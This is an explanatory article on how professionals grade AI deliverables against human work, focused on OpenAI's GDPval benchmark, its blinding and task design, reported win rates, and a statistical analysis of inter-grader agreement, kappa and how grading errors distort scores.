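# Professional graders comparing AI and human work across occupations

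## What it means for a professional to grade a piece of work

Professional grading measures AI systems by having people judge work from their own occupation. An evaluator gives an AI system the sort of job that a client or manager would give a lawyer, a nurse or a video editor, and someone in that occupation judges the deliverable, meaning the finished report, spreadsheet, drawing or video. Several large evaluations since 2025 have worked roughly this way. In GDPval, from OpenAI, professionals choose between a model's work and a human's. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, graders decide whether a client would accept the work.

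The conference poster *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) shows one real task. It comes from a private golf club in Hawaii, where people who are buying or building a home on the property can take a secondary membership and stay there in the meantime. A concierge has to write the official procedure for booking those stays so that the rest of the team can follow it, and deliver it as a branded PDF with screenshots. The request includes two Word files, one with the steps and one with the screenshots. A human professional made one PDF from this material, and OpenAI's GPT-5 made another.

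The grader has also worked as a concierge. They get the request, the two Word files and both PDFs, with no label showing who made which PDF. They pick the better one or call a tie, and write down why. This is a blind pairwise comparison, and the human's PDF is the reference deliverable. The AI's win-or-tie rate is the share of many such comparisons in which its version wins or ties.

An answer key would be of little use here, because two PDFs can contain the same steps and screenshots and still differ in whether a new concierge could work from them with a guest waiting at the desk. In the paper behind the poster, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) say they relied on experts because such tasks are hard to grade automatically. Their graders often weighed structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness. The same is largely true of grading a legal brief or a nursing care plan, two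 of the examples in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). It takes a lawyer to notice that a tidy brief leaves out the argument the judge will look for.

How closely a grader's expertise must match the work depends on the work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and screened graders with a questionnaire specific to it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) needed a closer match for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which scientists rated individual criticisms in peer reviews. They included a paper only if one of their scientists worked in its subfield.

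### The choices behind a grade

The same AI system can get very different scores in evaluations of this kind, depending on a few design choices.

The meaning of a grade depends partly on whether the grader sees a human deliverable. If so, a win means only that the AI's version beat this particular human's version. If the human did a poor job, the AI can win with work that nobody should use. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of cost savings ignore the possibility of a bad human deliverable. Without a human version, graders have to set the standard from their own experience, and one editor may accept work that another would send back. An evaluator can also show graders the human version but ask whether a client would accept the AI's work.

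Blinding is meant to keep graders' opinions about AI out of their verdicts, but it is hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, and they concede graders may have been able to guess the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude's outputs frequently used the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Blinding is even harder when there is no human version, because the grader will assume everything comes from an AI unless the evaluator mixes in some human work.

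A holistic judgment is one overall verdict, and it lets the grader decide that a single serious error outweighs everything else. A rubric is a written checklist of criteria, each of which the grader marks as met or not met. Rubrics make different graders look at the same things and leave a record of which criteria earned points. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, and on a checklist of thirty equally weighted items, work that leaves out a step in the booking procedure might lose only one point. In GDPval, human graders give overall verdicts, while the rubrics go to an automated grader, an AI system that judges deliverables in place of a human.

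Kim and colleagues asked graders whether a reviewer's criticism was correct, how significant it was if correct, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it if it was at least marginally significant. They preferred separate questions to one overall rating because an AI reviewer can be better than a human on one of these counts and worse on another.

Measuring agreement requires at least two graders per item. GDPval's design has three outputs from each model for each task and three graders for each output, which makes nine comparisons per model on each task. With three or more graders, researchers must also choose whether to define agreement as a unanimous verdict, a majority verdict, or the average agreement between pairs of graders. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers who face the same problem with doctors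 reading test results, reports that the average over pairs is the most common choice.

Finally, graders can find only what they have time to check. Ten minutes may be enough to see that a spreadsheet has the right tabs and a clean layout, but tracing its formulas back to the source files takes much longer. A grader who skips that step is largely grading appearance, regardless of the instructions.

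### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Vanbelle and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart-rate traces. They both call the same 6 traces abnormal and the same 11 normal, and they disagree on the other 3. Their percent agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. The first obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the second 45%. Had they handed out verdicts at those rates without looking at the traces, they would both have said "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 of the time and both "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 of the time, which adds up to 52%. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, takes this into account:

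kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the obstetricians this is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. The top of the fraction is the agreement they achieved beyond luck. The bottom, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, is what two perfectly agreeing raters would have achieved beyond luck. So a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than luck, and a negative value is worse than luck. (This version is Cohen's kappa, which uses each grader's own rate of verdicts. Other versions define luck differently, though for these traces they come out almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68.)

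The correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly every item gets the same verdict. Suppose two graders judge the same 100 AI deliverables, and each fails 95 and passes 5. If they were guessing independently at those rates, they would both fail an item 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both pass it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. They would therefore agree 90.5% of the time without examining any of the work.

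What the two graders actually have in common depends on how many of their five passes went to the same deliverables:

| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 91 | 8 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 92 | 6 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 94 | 2 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

In the top row, the graders do not agree on a single good deliverable, yet their percent agreement is still 90%. The whole range from total disagreement about the passes to total agreement about them therefore lies between 90% and 100%. A figure of "94% agreement" on such a set is much less informative than most readers will suppose.

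One remedy is to report agreement on each verdict separately. Agreement on passes is the number of shared passes divided by the average number of passes per grader. In the 94% row, agreement is 40% on passes (2 out of 5) and 97% on fails (92 out of 95). Vanbelle and colleagues show that overall percent agreement is an average of these two figures, weighted by how common each verdict is. When passes are rare, overall agreement therefore mostly reflects agreement on fails.

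Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that it can be near zero even when graders agree 85% of the time, especially when the items are much alike, because there are then few real differences to detect. It also becomes unstable. In the table above, one more shared pass changes it by 0.21. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* provides a clinical example, in which eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027. That low kappa doesn't mean the raters were careless. Kappa is best read alongside percent agreement, the pass rate and the sample size.

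An average over several graders can also hide one person with a different threshold. The full version of the obstetric example has five obstetricians. Four of them call between 6 and 9 of the 20 traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of traces on average, but without the fifth obstetrician the figure rises to 88%, and kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.75. The evaluator can attribute this difference to one strict grader only because the same five people read every trace, rather than a different set of readers for each one.

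### Agreement and accuracy

We can't tell from those numbers whether the fifth obstetrician was wrong. That doctor may have been too quick to worry, or may have been the only one of the five to see the trouble. To decide, we would have to know which babies were in danger. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that the true category is usually unknown, which is why researchers use repeated ratings instead.

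When we know whether a piece of work is good enough, we can sort a grader's mistakes into two kinds. A false acceptance is passing defective work, such as a booking procedure with a missing step. A false rejection is failing work that is good enough, perhaps because the layout looks odd. The consequences are rarely equal, because a false rejection wastes a usable document while a false acceptance puts a defective one into use. Patwardhan and colleagues note that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

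Kappa cannot detect either kind of mistake. In the bottom row of the table, both graders pass the same five deliverables and kappa is 1. Those five may all be sound, or they may all contain the same sort of hidden error that neither grader had the time or training to find, which would make every acceptance false. The graders' verdicts and the agreement figures would be identical in both cases.

False acceptance also causes more trouble when most of the work is defective. Suppose only 2 of 100 deliverables are good enough, and a careful grader passes both but also wrongly passes 5% of the defective ones. Five percent of 98 is about 5, so the grader passes about 7 deliverables, most of them defective. The measured pass rate is more than three times the true one, even though the grader judged about 95 of the 100 deliverables correctly.

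Graders in a pairwise comparison do not pass or fail anything, so the two terms apply less directly. The nearest equivalent is preferring a deliverable with a serious hidden defect to a sound one. A written justification shows whether the grader noticed the defect and forgave it or never saw it. Verdicts without reasons can also mislead because, as Kim and colleagues point out about peer review, two reviewers can reach the same recommendation while finding entirely different problems in the paper.

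When an evaluator reports that professionals graded an AI's work, whether the graders agree with one another, whether they are right, and whether the work is good are separate questions. Repeated grading of the same items can show whether the graders agree. Checking whether they are right requires some independent knowledge of the work, such as knowledge of a planted defect, an error the evaluator put there on purpose. The scores are evidence of the work's quality only to the extent that the graders are right, and only relative to the standard they applied.

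The level of agreement among graders is easy to misread. Graders may agree almost perfectly because the AI's work is obviously bad. Low agreement can mean that the AI's work and the human's are both good, and so close in quality that competent graders are choosing by taste, but it can also mean that the graders aren't paying attention. If every grader in a pairwise comparison chose at random, the AI would win about half the time, just as it would if its work were as good as the human professionals'.

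Averaging over many graders tends to cancel out their individual quirks, so a win rate can be fairly steady even when any two graders often disagree. But averaging doesn't correct for anything that the whole profession overlooks, or that no one has time to notice in a short grading session.

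## GDPval: industry professionals choosing between model and human work

The golf-club booking procedure is one of 1,320 tasks in GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. OpenAI named it after gross domestic product because the tasks come from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Its researchers wanted evidence of AI's economic effects sooner than data on adoption and growth could provide it, since earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. They presented *GDPval* in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference paper differs from the 2025 preprint in a few places, and some of the differences change what the results appear to show.

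### How OpenAI built the tasks

The conference version of *GDPval* starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, the researchers chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. They took each occupation's tasks from a US Department of Labor database and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label each task as digital or not. They kept occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital. This left 44 occupations (retail has only four), whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's list includes lawyers, accountants, software developers, pharmacists, private detectives and film editors.

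GDPval includes registered nurses but does not test bedside care. OpenAI left out manual work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. The win rate for nurses therefore covers only the documents they produce.

People from these occupations wrote the tasks, drawing on work they had done. They had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. A reviewer first had to approve a practice task from each writer. OpenAI's models then screened every submission for faults, such as missing files or a task that would take only five minutes. At least three people, and five on average, then reviewed each task. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone in the same occupation judged whether it was typical and whether a colleague could do it from the materials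 supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer on revisions.

OpenAI says the average task takes a professional about seven hours. An appendix table lists an average of nine and a half hours for the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, though half of those take five hours or less and the longest takes 100.

All the paper's main results come from these 220 tasks, five for each occupation. That may be enough for an overall average, but it is a small sample for any single occupation. A model's win rate for lawyers is based on five tasks, however many lawyers grade the results. The public subset covers 208 of the 1,470 Labor Department tasks that OpenAI counted, or about 14%.

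### One task from request to verdict

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* describes one of the more demanding tasks. A mechanical engineer receives technical specifications and must design a test bench for a cable-winding system, then submit a 3D model of the bench and a PowerPoint presentation about it.

The engineer who wrote the task makes the human version of both files. Each AI model then gets the same request and specifications and makes three separate attempts. The engineer works in ordinary graphical software, while OpenAI's models write code. The software list in the *GDPval* preprint includes CadQuery, a code library for building 3D models. The models can't ask questions about the specifications or revise their designs after a colleague has looked at them.

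Another mechanical engineer then opens the unlabelled deliverables alongside the request and specifications. A careful grader would check whether the dimensions match the specifications, whether a workshop could build the bench, and whether the slides show the same design as the 3D model. The grader ranks the versions and writes a justification. Three graders judge each attempt, so a model gets 1,980 verdicts across the public subset.

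The grader judges the two cable-winding bench designs from the files, without building or testing either bench. A comparison takes over an hour on average.

### The 2025 results

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the best score in 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be better than or as good as the human's. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, had a win-or-tie rate of 38.8%, according to OpenAI's later release post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored about 12%. Both versions of the paper give Claude's 47.6%, but the preprint describes it as "just over half" of the tasks, which the conference version corrects to "just under half".

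The models had different tools. OpenAI ran its own models with web search, a tool for running code and a long list of preinstalled software. It ran Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 through their makers' own apps, partly so that Claude could use a new file-creation feature. This seriously handicapped Gemini and Grok. According to a table in the conference version of *GDPval*, Grok could return only plain text files and Gemini only text or speech audio, so neither could have produced the PowerPoint file in the cable task. Graders often marked both models down because promised files were missing. That was a fair assessment of the products, but it is little evidence of how well the models could do the engineering.

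Scores also varied with the kind of work. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model scored low. Claude led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. OpenAI's researchers attribute this to Claude's stronger visual design, but note that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

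The researchers are less consistent about GPT-5's strengths. The preprint of *GDPval* credits it with accuracy, meaning that it followed instructions carefully and calculated correctly. The conference version credits it with following instructions, for example by including every section the client asked for. At launch, OpenAI had also credited it with accuracy, but gave finding specialist knowledge as the example. Summarizing the results as Claude winning on looks and GPT-5 on accuracy would therefore hide how much the description of GPT-5's strength changed.

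### Why graders preferred the human's work

The graders' written justifications give a more detailed picture. OpenAI's researchers used a model to sort them into types of failure, and the conference version of *GDPval* gives the share of comparisons with each type. Adding up the subtypes produces these totals:

| Reason in the grader's justification | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
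|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Not following instructions (missing files, content or visuals, wrong format) | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Total | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

In these figures, Claude followed instructions slightly better than GPT-5, and GPT-5 did better on factual errors by half a percentage point. The table also conflicts with the preprint, where GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the later figures, all four models had more instruction failures than formatting failures.

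The table shows that graders rarely gave a factual error as their reason, which is a narrower finding than the researchers' conclusion that factual errors were relatively rare. Graders could not write about a wrong number they had overlooked, and a grader who rejected a deliverable because the spreadsheet was missing had little need to check the remaining figures. The researchers add in the preprint that each justification got at most one label, so a deliverable with a missing section and a wrong total would count under only one of those problems.

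Most of the losses have no label. The listed failures account for at most 14.8 points of Claude's 52.4% loss rate and at most 18.1 points of GPT-5's 61.2%. The researchers left the label blank when a justification was unclear, so some of the remaining losses may involve the same failures. But in many of them, the model's work was probably usable and the grader preferred the human's. When other experts re-examined a set of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

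### How far looks sway the graders

More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 made had stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what OpenAI's researchers call egregious formatting errors. To try to remove these errors, the researchers wrote a prompt general enough for any of the tasks. In it, they instructed the model to turn every page or slide into an image, look at it, and fix any text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read. They also banned emojis and an unusual hyphen character that some computers display badly, specified safe fonts, and required a last check of the files against the request.

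The conference version of *GDPval* reports that the share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its own files this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5's win rate with human graders rose by 5 percentage points. By comparison, the largest gain OpenAI got from raising GPT-5's reasoning effort, the amount of computation it uses before answering, was 6.1 points.

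The 5-point gain is not a reliable measure of how much appearance matters. Along with the new prompt, the researchers let the model fetch web pages and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which a second copy of GPT-5 picked the best. Either change could have improved the content, as could the check against the request. But nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, so it is unknown how GPT-5 would have scored with clean slides throughout. The black squares may also have shown graders which PDF came from the AI, in which case part of the gain came from removing that clue.

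A gain that came entirely from formatting could still reflect sound judgment, since a PDF full of black squares is a real defect that a professional is right to mark down. It would be more worrying if a clean layout led graders to accept content they would otherwise have rejected. An evaluator could test for this by giving graders the same content in a plain and a polished version and counting how often the polish changes the verdict. OpenAI's experiment could not isolate the effect of layout, because GPT-5 made new deliverables and the content could change too.

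The experiment shows that a page of instructions about fonts and slides, with a few extra tools, can move a score by five points, though these changes have little to do with knowledge of the occupation. Five points is more than half of the 8.8-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better at accounting or engineering.

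### Who the models were up against

OpenAI admits that stylistic habits, such as em dashes and Grok's use of its own name, may have revealed its own and its competitors' models to graders. The blinding probably had other weaknesses. Every comparison on a task uses the same human deliverable, and *GDPval* measures review time from the first time each expert graded a given question, which implies that some experts graded the same question more than once. Those experts would have seen one deliverable again while the other changed. The preprint also describes graders ranking "two or more" deliverables at a time, and the human one might stand out in a set with several AI versions.

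OpenAI lists telltale signs that could reveal whether a model or a person did the work, but gives no figure for how often graders recognised them. We cannot tell which way this biased the results, because graders might mark down work that looks machine-made or be impressed that a machine made it. Evaluators can measure the bias by asking graders to guess the source after each verdict, then comparing the win rates for right and wrong guesses.

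OpenAI confirms that graders compared the models' work with deliverables made by the same people who wrote the requests. A writer knows what the request was meant to produce, including anything the wording fails to convey, and may have started from an existing piece of work. Reviewers' comments may also have improved the human version, whereas the models had only one attempt. OpenAI treats the request and the deliverable as parts of one task and had writers revise their tasks after each review.

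GDPval compares models with only one professional's work on each task. Another lawyer might have written a much better brief, or a worse one. To calibrate the scores, OpenAI would need a second professional to do the same tasks from the written request alone. If that person won or tied in 35% of comparisons with the task writer, Claude's 47.6% would be better than an ordinary professional's result, but if the figure were 60%, Claude would be well behind. OpenAI's researchers describe the best models of 2025 as approaching parity with industry experts, but without a second human version it is hard to say what score would count as parity.

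### Fully specified requests

In GDPval, models get everything they need in a single request. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 8% as underspecified. But people at work can also find out what a client wants in other ways. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write.

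OpenAI tested part of this by shortening the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The conference version of *GDPval* reports that the cuts removed hints about where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the public subset, so its win rates cannot be compared with the main results.

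The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline is specific to AI. The researchers describe collecting new deliverables from GPT-5 but not from professionals, who might also have done worse with only the shorter request. Unlike GPT-5, though, a professional could have asked for clarification. Testing whether a model asks for clarification when it should would require letting it ask, which the researchers say they are working on.

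GDPval also acknowledges that 30 tasks per occupation is a limited sample of knowledge work. Because grading by professionals is expensive, it offers an automated grader, though not as a full substitute. It distinguishes what models can do from what employers adopt, and says the results should not inform decisions about hiring, firing or pay.

### Scores since 2025

OpenAI has published much higher scores since then. In December 2025 it announced that GPT-5.2 Thinking had won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons, and called it the first OpenAI model to perform at or above the level of a human expert on GDPval. OpenAI attributes that figure to expert human judges, and it gives clear wins separately, from which the shares of ties and losses follow:

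| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% |

More than half of the improvement in win-or-tie rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking came from ties, which rose from 3.3% to 21.1% of comparisons. With 21.1% ties, a model exactly as good as the task writers would have a win-or-tie rate of about 61%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 70.9%, so its lead over the human versions is smaller than a comparison with 50% would suggest, though it was still clearly ahead, with 49.8% wins against 29.1% losses. It also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked.

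One judge's reaction to an especially good output, quoted by OpenAI, was mostly about presentation. The judge wrote that the work appeared "to have been done by a professional company with staff" and praised its layout and advice, but added that one of the two deliverables still had some minor errors.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) then reported a GDPval score of 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI had worked particularly on the model's spreadsheets, presentations and documents. In a separate test, human raters preferred its presentations to GPT-5.2's in 68% of comparisons, which OpenAI attributes to stronger aesthetics, more visual variety and better use of generated images. Better visual presentation may also explain some of the higher GDPval score, although the content may have improved too.

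GPT-5.5 has the highest score of the series, at 84.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports this score alongside 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* criticises OpenAI's published results for allowing only limited comparison, because several other benchmarks have no scores for competing models.

It is less clear who graded the work behind the two highest scores than it was for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.4 result covers the tasks and reasoning settings but not the graders, and the table with GPT-5.5's score has only percentages. So the rise from 70.9% to 84.9% may not be based entirely on human judgments. Small differences near the top are also hard to interpret. If these scores still rest on the 220 public tasks, the 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 equal about four tasks. The Pro versions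 of both models, which OpenAI sells for maximum performance, scored slightly lower than the standard ones, at 82.0% and 82.3%.

Developers can also train models for this kind of work. At launch, OpenAI reported that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The requests and reference files for the public tasks have been online since then. A rising score is therefore harder to interpret, because a model could improve on requests of this form faster than on professional work in general. Later models did not necessarily train on the test itself, though, and practice on realistic office work may well help with other office work.

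OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra later in 2026. The professional-work section of the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on benchmarks such as AutomationBench (41.4%) and BenchCAD (95.9%) and on internal design and data-science tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* follow-up for business customers has no GDPval score either, and neither post gives a reason.

GDPval scores may already have been too high to distinguish the newest models. In the original paper, the researchers described the win rate as a measure with no upper limit, because they could replace the human deliverables with a strong model's once models got too good. The test could then still rank models, but it would no longer compare them with professionals. Without a score for Astra on the original tasks, we do not know how its work would compare with the human deliverables, which GPT-5.5 had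 matched or beaten in 84.9% of comparisons.

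## How often GDPval's graders agreed with one another

Three professionals judged each deliverable in GDPval, and they often disagreed about which version was better. *GDPval* reports that two graders of the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time on average. The researchers calculated this figure to assess their automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time. The disagreement also affects how to interpret the win rates, because it limits how much any one verdict can tell us about the quality of the work.

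### What the 70.8% counts

The researchers turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

GDPval scores the agreement between two graders as 100% if both prefer the model's work, 0% if one prefers the model's work and the other prefers the human's, and 50% if only one of them calls a tie.

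Suppose one mechanical engineer prefers the model's design for the cable-winding test bench, another calls a tie, and a third prefers the human's design. The two pairs that include the tie each score 50%, and the pair with opposite preferences scores 0%, so agreement on this deliverable is 33%. The researchers calculate this average for every deliverable with at least two graders, then average the results across deliverables. They left out 12 of the 220 public tasks because their automated grader could not reliably handle them.

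If we ignore ties, an average agreement of 70.8% between pairs of graders implies that all three graders agreed on about 56% of deliverables. They split two to one on the other 44%, where the result depends on which grader you ask. These figures follow because a unanimous verdict scores 100%, while a split scores 33% because only one of the three pairs matches.

### How much agreement luck would produce

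As with the obstetricians, luck accounts for some of this agreement. Call the shares of wins, ties and losses w, t and l, and suppose that two graders hand out verdicts at those rates without opening the files. One grader says "win" and the other "loss" with probability 2wl, and their scores are then a full point apart. One calls a tie and the other does not with probability 2t(w + l), but that gap is only half a point, so it adds t(w + l) to the average gap. Subtracting the average gap from 1 gives

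chance agreement = 1 − [2wl + t(w + l)]

With OpenAI's shares for GPT-5 (35.5% wins, 3.3% ties and 61.2% losses), chance agreement is about 53%. If GPT-5's graders agreed at the average rate of 70.8%, then their chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, was

(0.708 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) ≈ 0.37

The exact number of ties hardly matters here. With 39% wins, 10% ties and 51% losses, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa 0.40. (The cost analysis in *GDPval* gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0% and defines a win as the model's deliverable being rated better. Since OpenAI's later figures are 35.5% for clear wins and 38.8% for wins or ties, the 39.0% almost certainly includes ties.)

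However, the 70.8% is an average over seven models, and chance agreement differs a lot between them. The table below shows it for five of the seven, counting ties as wins:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% |

Graders nearly always preferred the human's version to GPT-4o's, so they would agree on that model's work about 78% of the time by chance. Across these five models, chance agreement averages about 59%. Correcting the observed agreement of 70.8% for chance gives a kappa of only 0.29. This estimate is rough because the 70.8% also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but the kappa is probably about 0.3 to 0.4. The graders shared some standard of quality but were far from applying it uniformly.

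The table is also relevant to the paper's finding that agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers say this is because weak models' outputs are easier to tell apart from human work and less likely to be chosen. The first reason is plausible, since a grader can easily see, for example, that a promised spreadsheet is missing. The second raises agreement by chance alone, because two graders who both rarely choose a model's output will usually agree. Higher percent agreement on GPT-4o is therefore not in itself evidence that graders judged its work more reliably than Claude's.

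The Remote Labor Index reported 94.4% agreement, compared with GDPval's 70.8%, but nearly all the AI work in the Remote Labor Index failed, so the higher figure doesn't mean that its graders were better.

### Why GDPval reports no kappa

*GDPval* decides against the standard measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. It describes them as "less directly applicable" because its graders' verdicts are ordinal, with a tie ranked between a loss and a win.

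This is a weak reason, because statisticians have had a weighted version of kappa for ordered verdicts since the 1960s, and Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version too. Ordinary kappa ignores order and would treat a tie against a win as total disagreement, but weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With three evenly spaced verdicts, its usual linear weights are 100% for a match, 50% for verdicts one step apart and 0% for verdicts two steps apart, which is GDPval's formula. The researchers had therefore already calculated the observed agreement used in weighted kappa, and only had to subtract the chance level, as in the calculation above.

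Ties were also rare for GPT-5, at about one verdict in thirty, so even an unweighted kappa would have given a similar result. Kappa is unstable when almost every verdict is the same, as with GPT-4o, and that would have been a better reason for caution.

### What grading errors do to a win rate

Random mistakes by graders pull the model's score towards 50%, unless its true win rate is already 50%. In that case, mistakes that favour the model cancel out those that favour the human.

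A simple model shows how strong the pull could be. Suppose that one deliverable in each comparison really is better, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two graders agree if they are both right or both wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For this to equal 70.8%, e has to be about 18%. The observed win rate is then

observed rate = true rate × (1 − e) + (1 − true rate) × e

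If GPT-5's version is really better in 33 of 100 comparisons, graders correctly credit it with about 27 of those and miss 6. They also wrongly credit it with about 12 of the other 67, which gives it 39 wins, close to the score it actually received. The errors add more wins than they remove because GPT-5's version is worse in most of the comparisons.

The same correction would lower Claude's score only slightly, from 47.6% to about 46%, because it was already close to 50%. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 would grow from 9 points to about 14. This kind of noise makes models look more alike. It also makes them look closer to the professionals than they are, whether they are behind or ahead.

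The graders' error rate can't be the same for every model. If it were always 18%, a model that should never win would still score 18%, but GPT-4o scored 12.5%. No model could score above 82% either, yet OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Those two scores are weaker evidence because they count ties as wins and it is unclear who did the grading. GPT-4o's score came from the original human graders and is enough by itself to rule out a constant 18%.

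Graders probably make very few mistakes when a file is missing and many when they compare two competent legal briefs. The correction from 39% to 33% therefore illustrates the direction and rough size of the effect, but 33% is not precise enough to quote as GPT-5's real score.

The assumption that graders make errors independently is also doubtful. Graders who all miss the same hidden defect count as agreeing, so shared mistakes would make the true error rate higher than the 70.8% agreement rate implies.

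### Why the ranking may still be sound

Disagreement among graders doesn't make GDPval's ranking of models arbitrary. If graders err equally often on every model, their errors shrink the gaps between models by the same proportion and don't change their order. Each model also has 1,980 verdicts. If those were independent, the typical random error in a score like GPT-5's would be about one percentage point. The actual error is somewhat larger because nine verdicts share each task and human deliverable, but one erratic grader is unlikely to change the order of two models that are nine points apart.

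More verdicts of the same kind would make the score steadier but wouldn't remove the pull towards 50%. Even with a million verdicts, GPT-5 would still score 39% in the simple model with an 18% error rate. Combining the three graders' verdicts before scoring would reduce this pull. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens about 8% of the time if each errs 18% of the time. GPT-5's score would then be about 36%, roughly halfway from 39% to the true 33%. The researchers already had three graders for each deliverable, so this would have required no extra grading.

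### Mistakes or differences in taste

The simple model also assumes that one deliverable is better and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. This is reasonable when one spreadsheet has the wrong total, but much less so when two editors disagree about whether an article should open with an anecdote.

Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, and that in every comparison 82% of the profession prefers one version and 18% prefers the other. Two graders picked at random would again agree 70.8% of the time, because the arithmetic is the same. But GPT-5's 39% would need no correction. It would be the probability that a randomly chosen professional likes GPT-5's version at least as much as the human's, which is useful to know if you are sending the work to a client whose tastes you can't predict.

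Most of GDPval's tasks probably involve both. A pharmacist's document can contain a wrong dose, about which there is a fact of the matter, and also a layout that some pharmacists like and others don't. The agreement figure alone cannot separate the two. One way to do it would be to give graders some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Graders who reverse themselves are probably guessing or not paying close attention, while graders who stick to a minority view are more likely to be expressing a real preference. (They might also have overlooked the same error twice, so the written justifications would still be needed.)

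### What a score near 50% can mean

Agreement between graders matters most for Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6%, because that score is the basis for saying that AI was approaching parity with professionals. The score could mean that Claude's work and the human's were of equal quality, that graders couldn't tell good work from bad, or that Claude's work was clearly better on about half of the tasks and clearly worse on the rest. An employer would plan very differently for the last case.

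It would help to know how often graders agreed on Claude's own deliverables. They would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement would suggest that Claude's deliverable was clearly better in some pairs and the human's in others. Agreement of 52% could mean either that the deliverables were close in quality or that the graders couldn't tell which was better. An evaluator would need pairs in which the better deliverable is already known to distinguish between these explanations.

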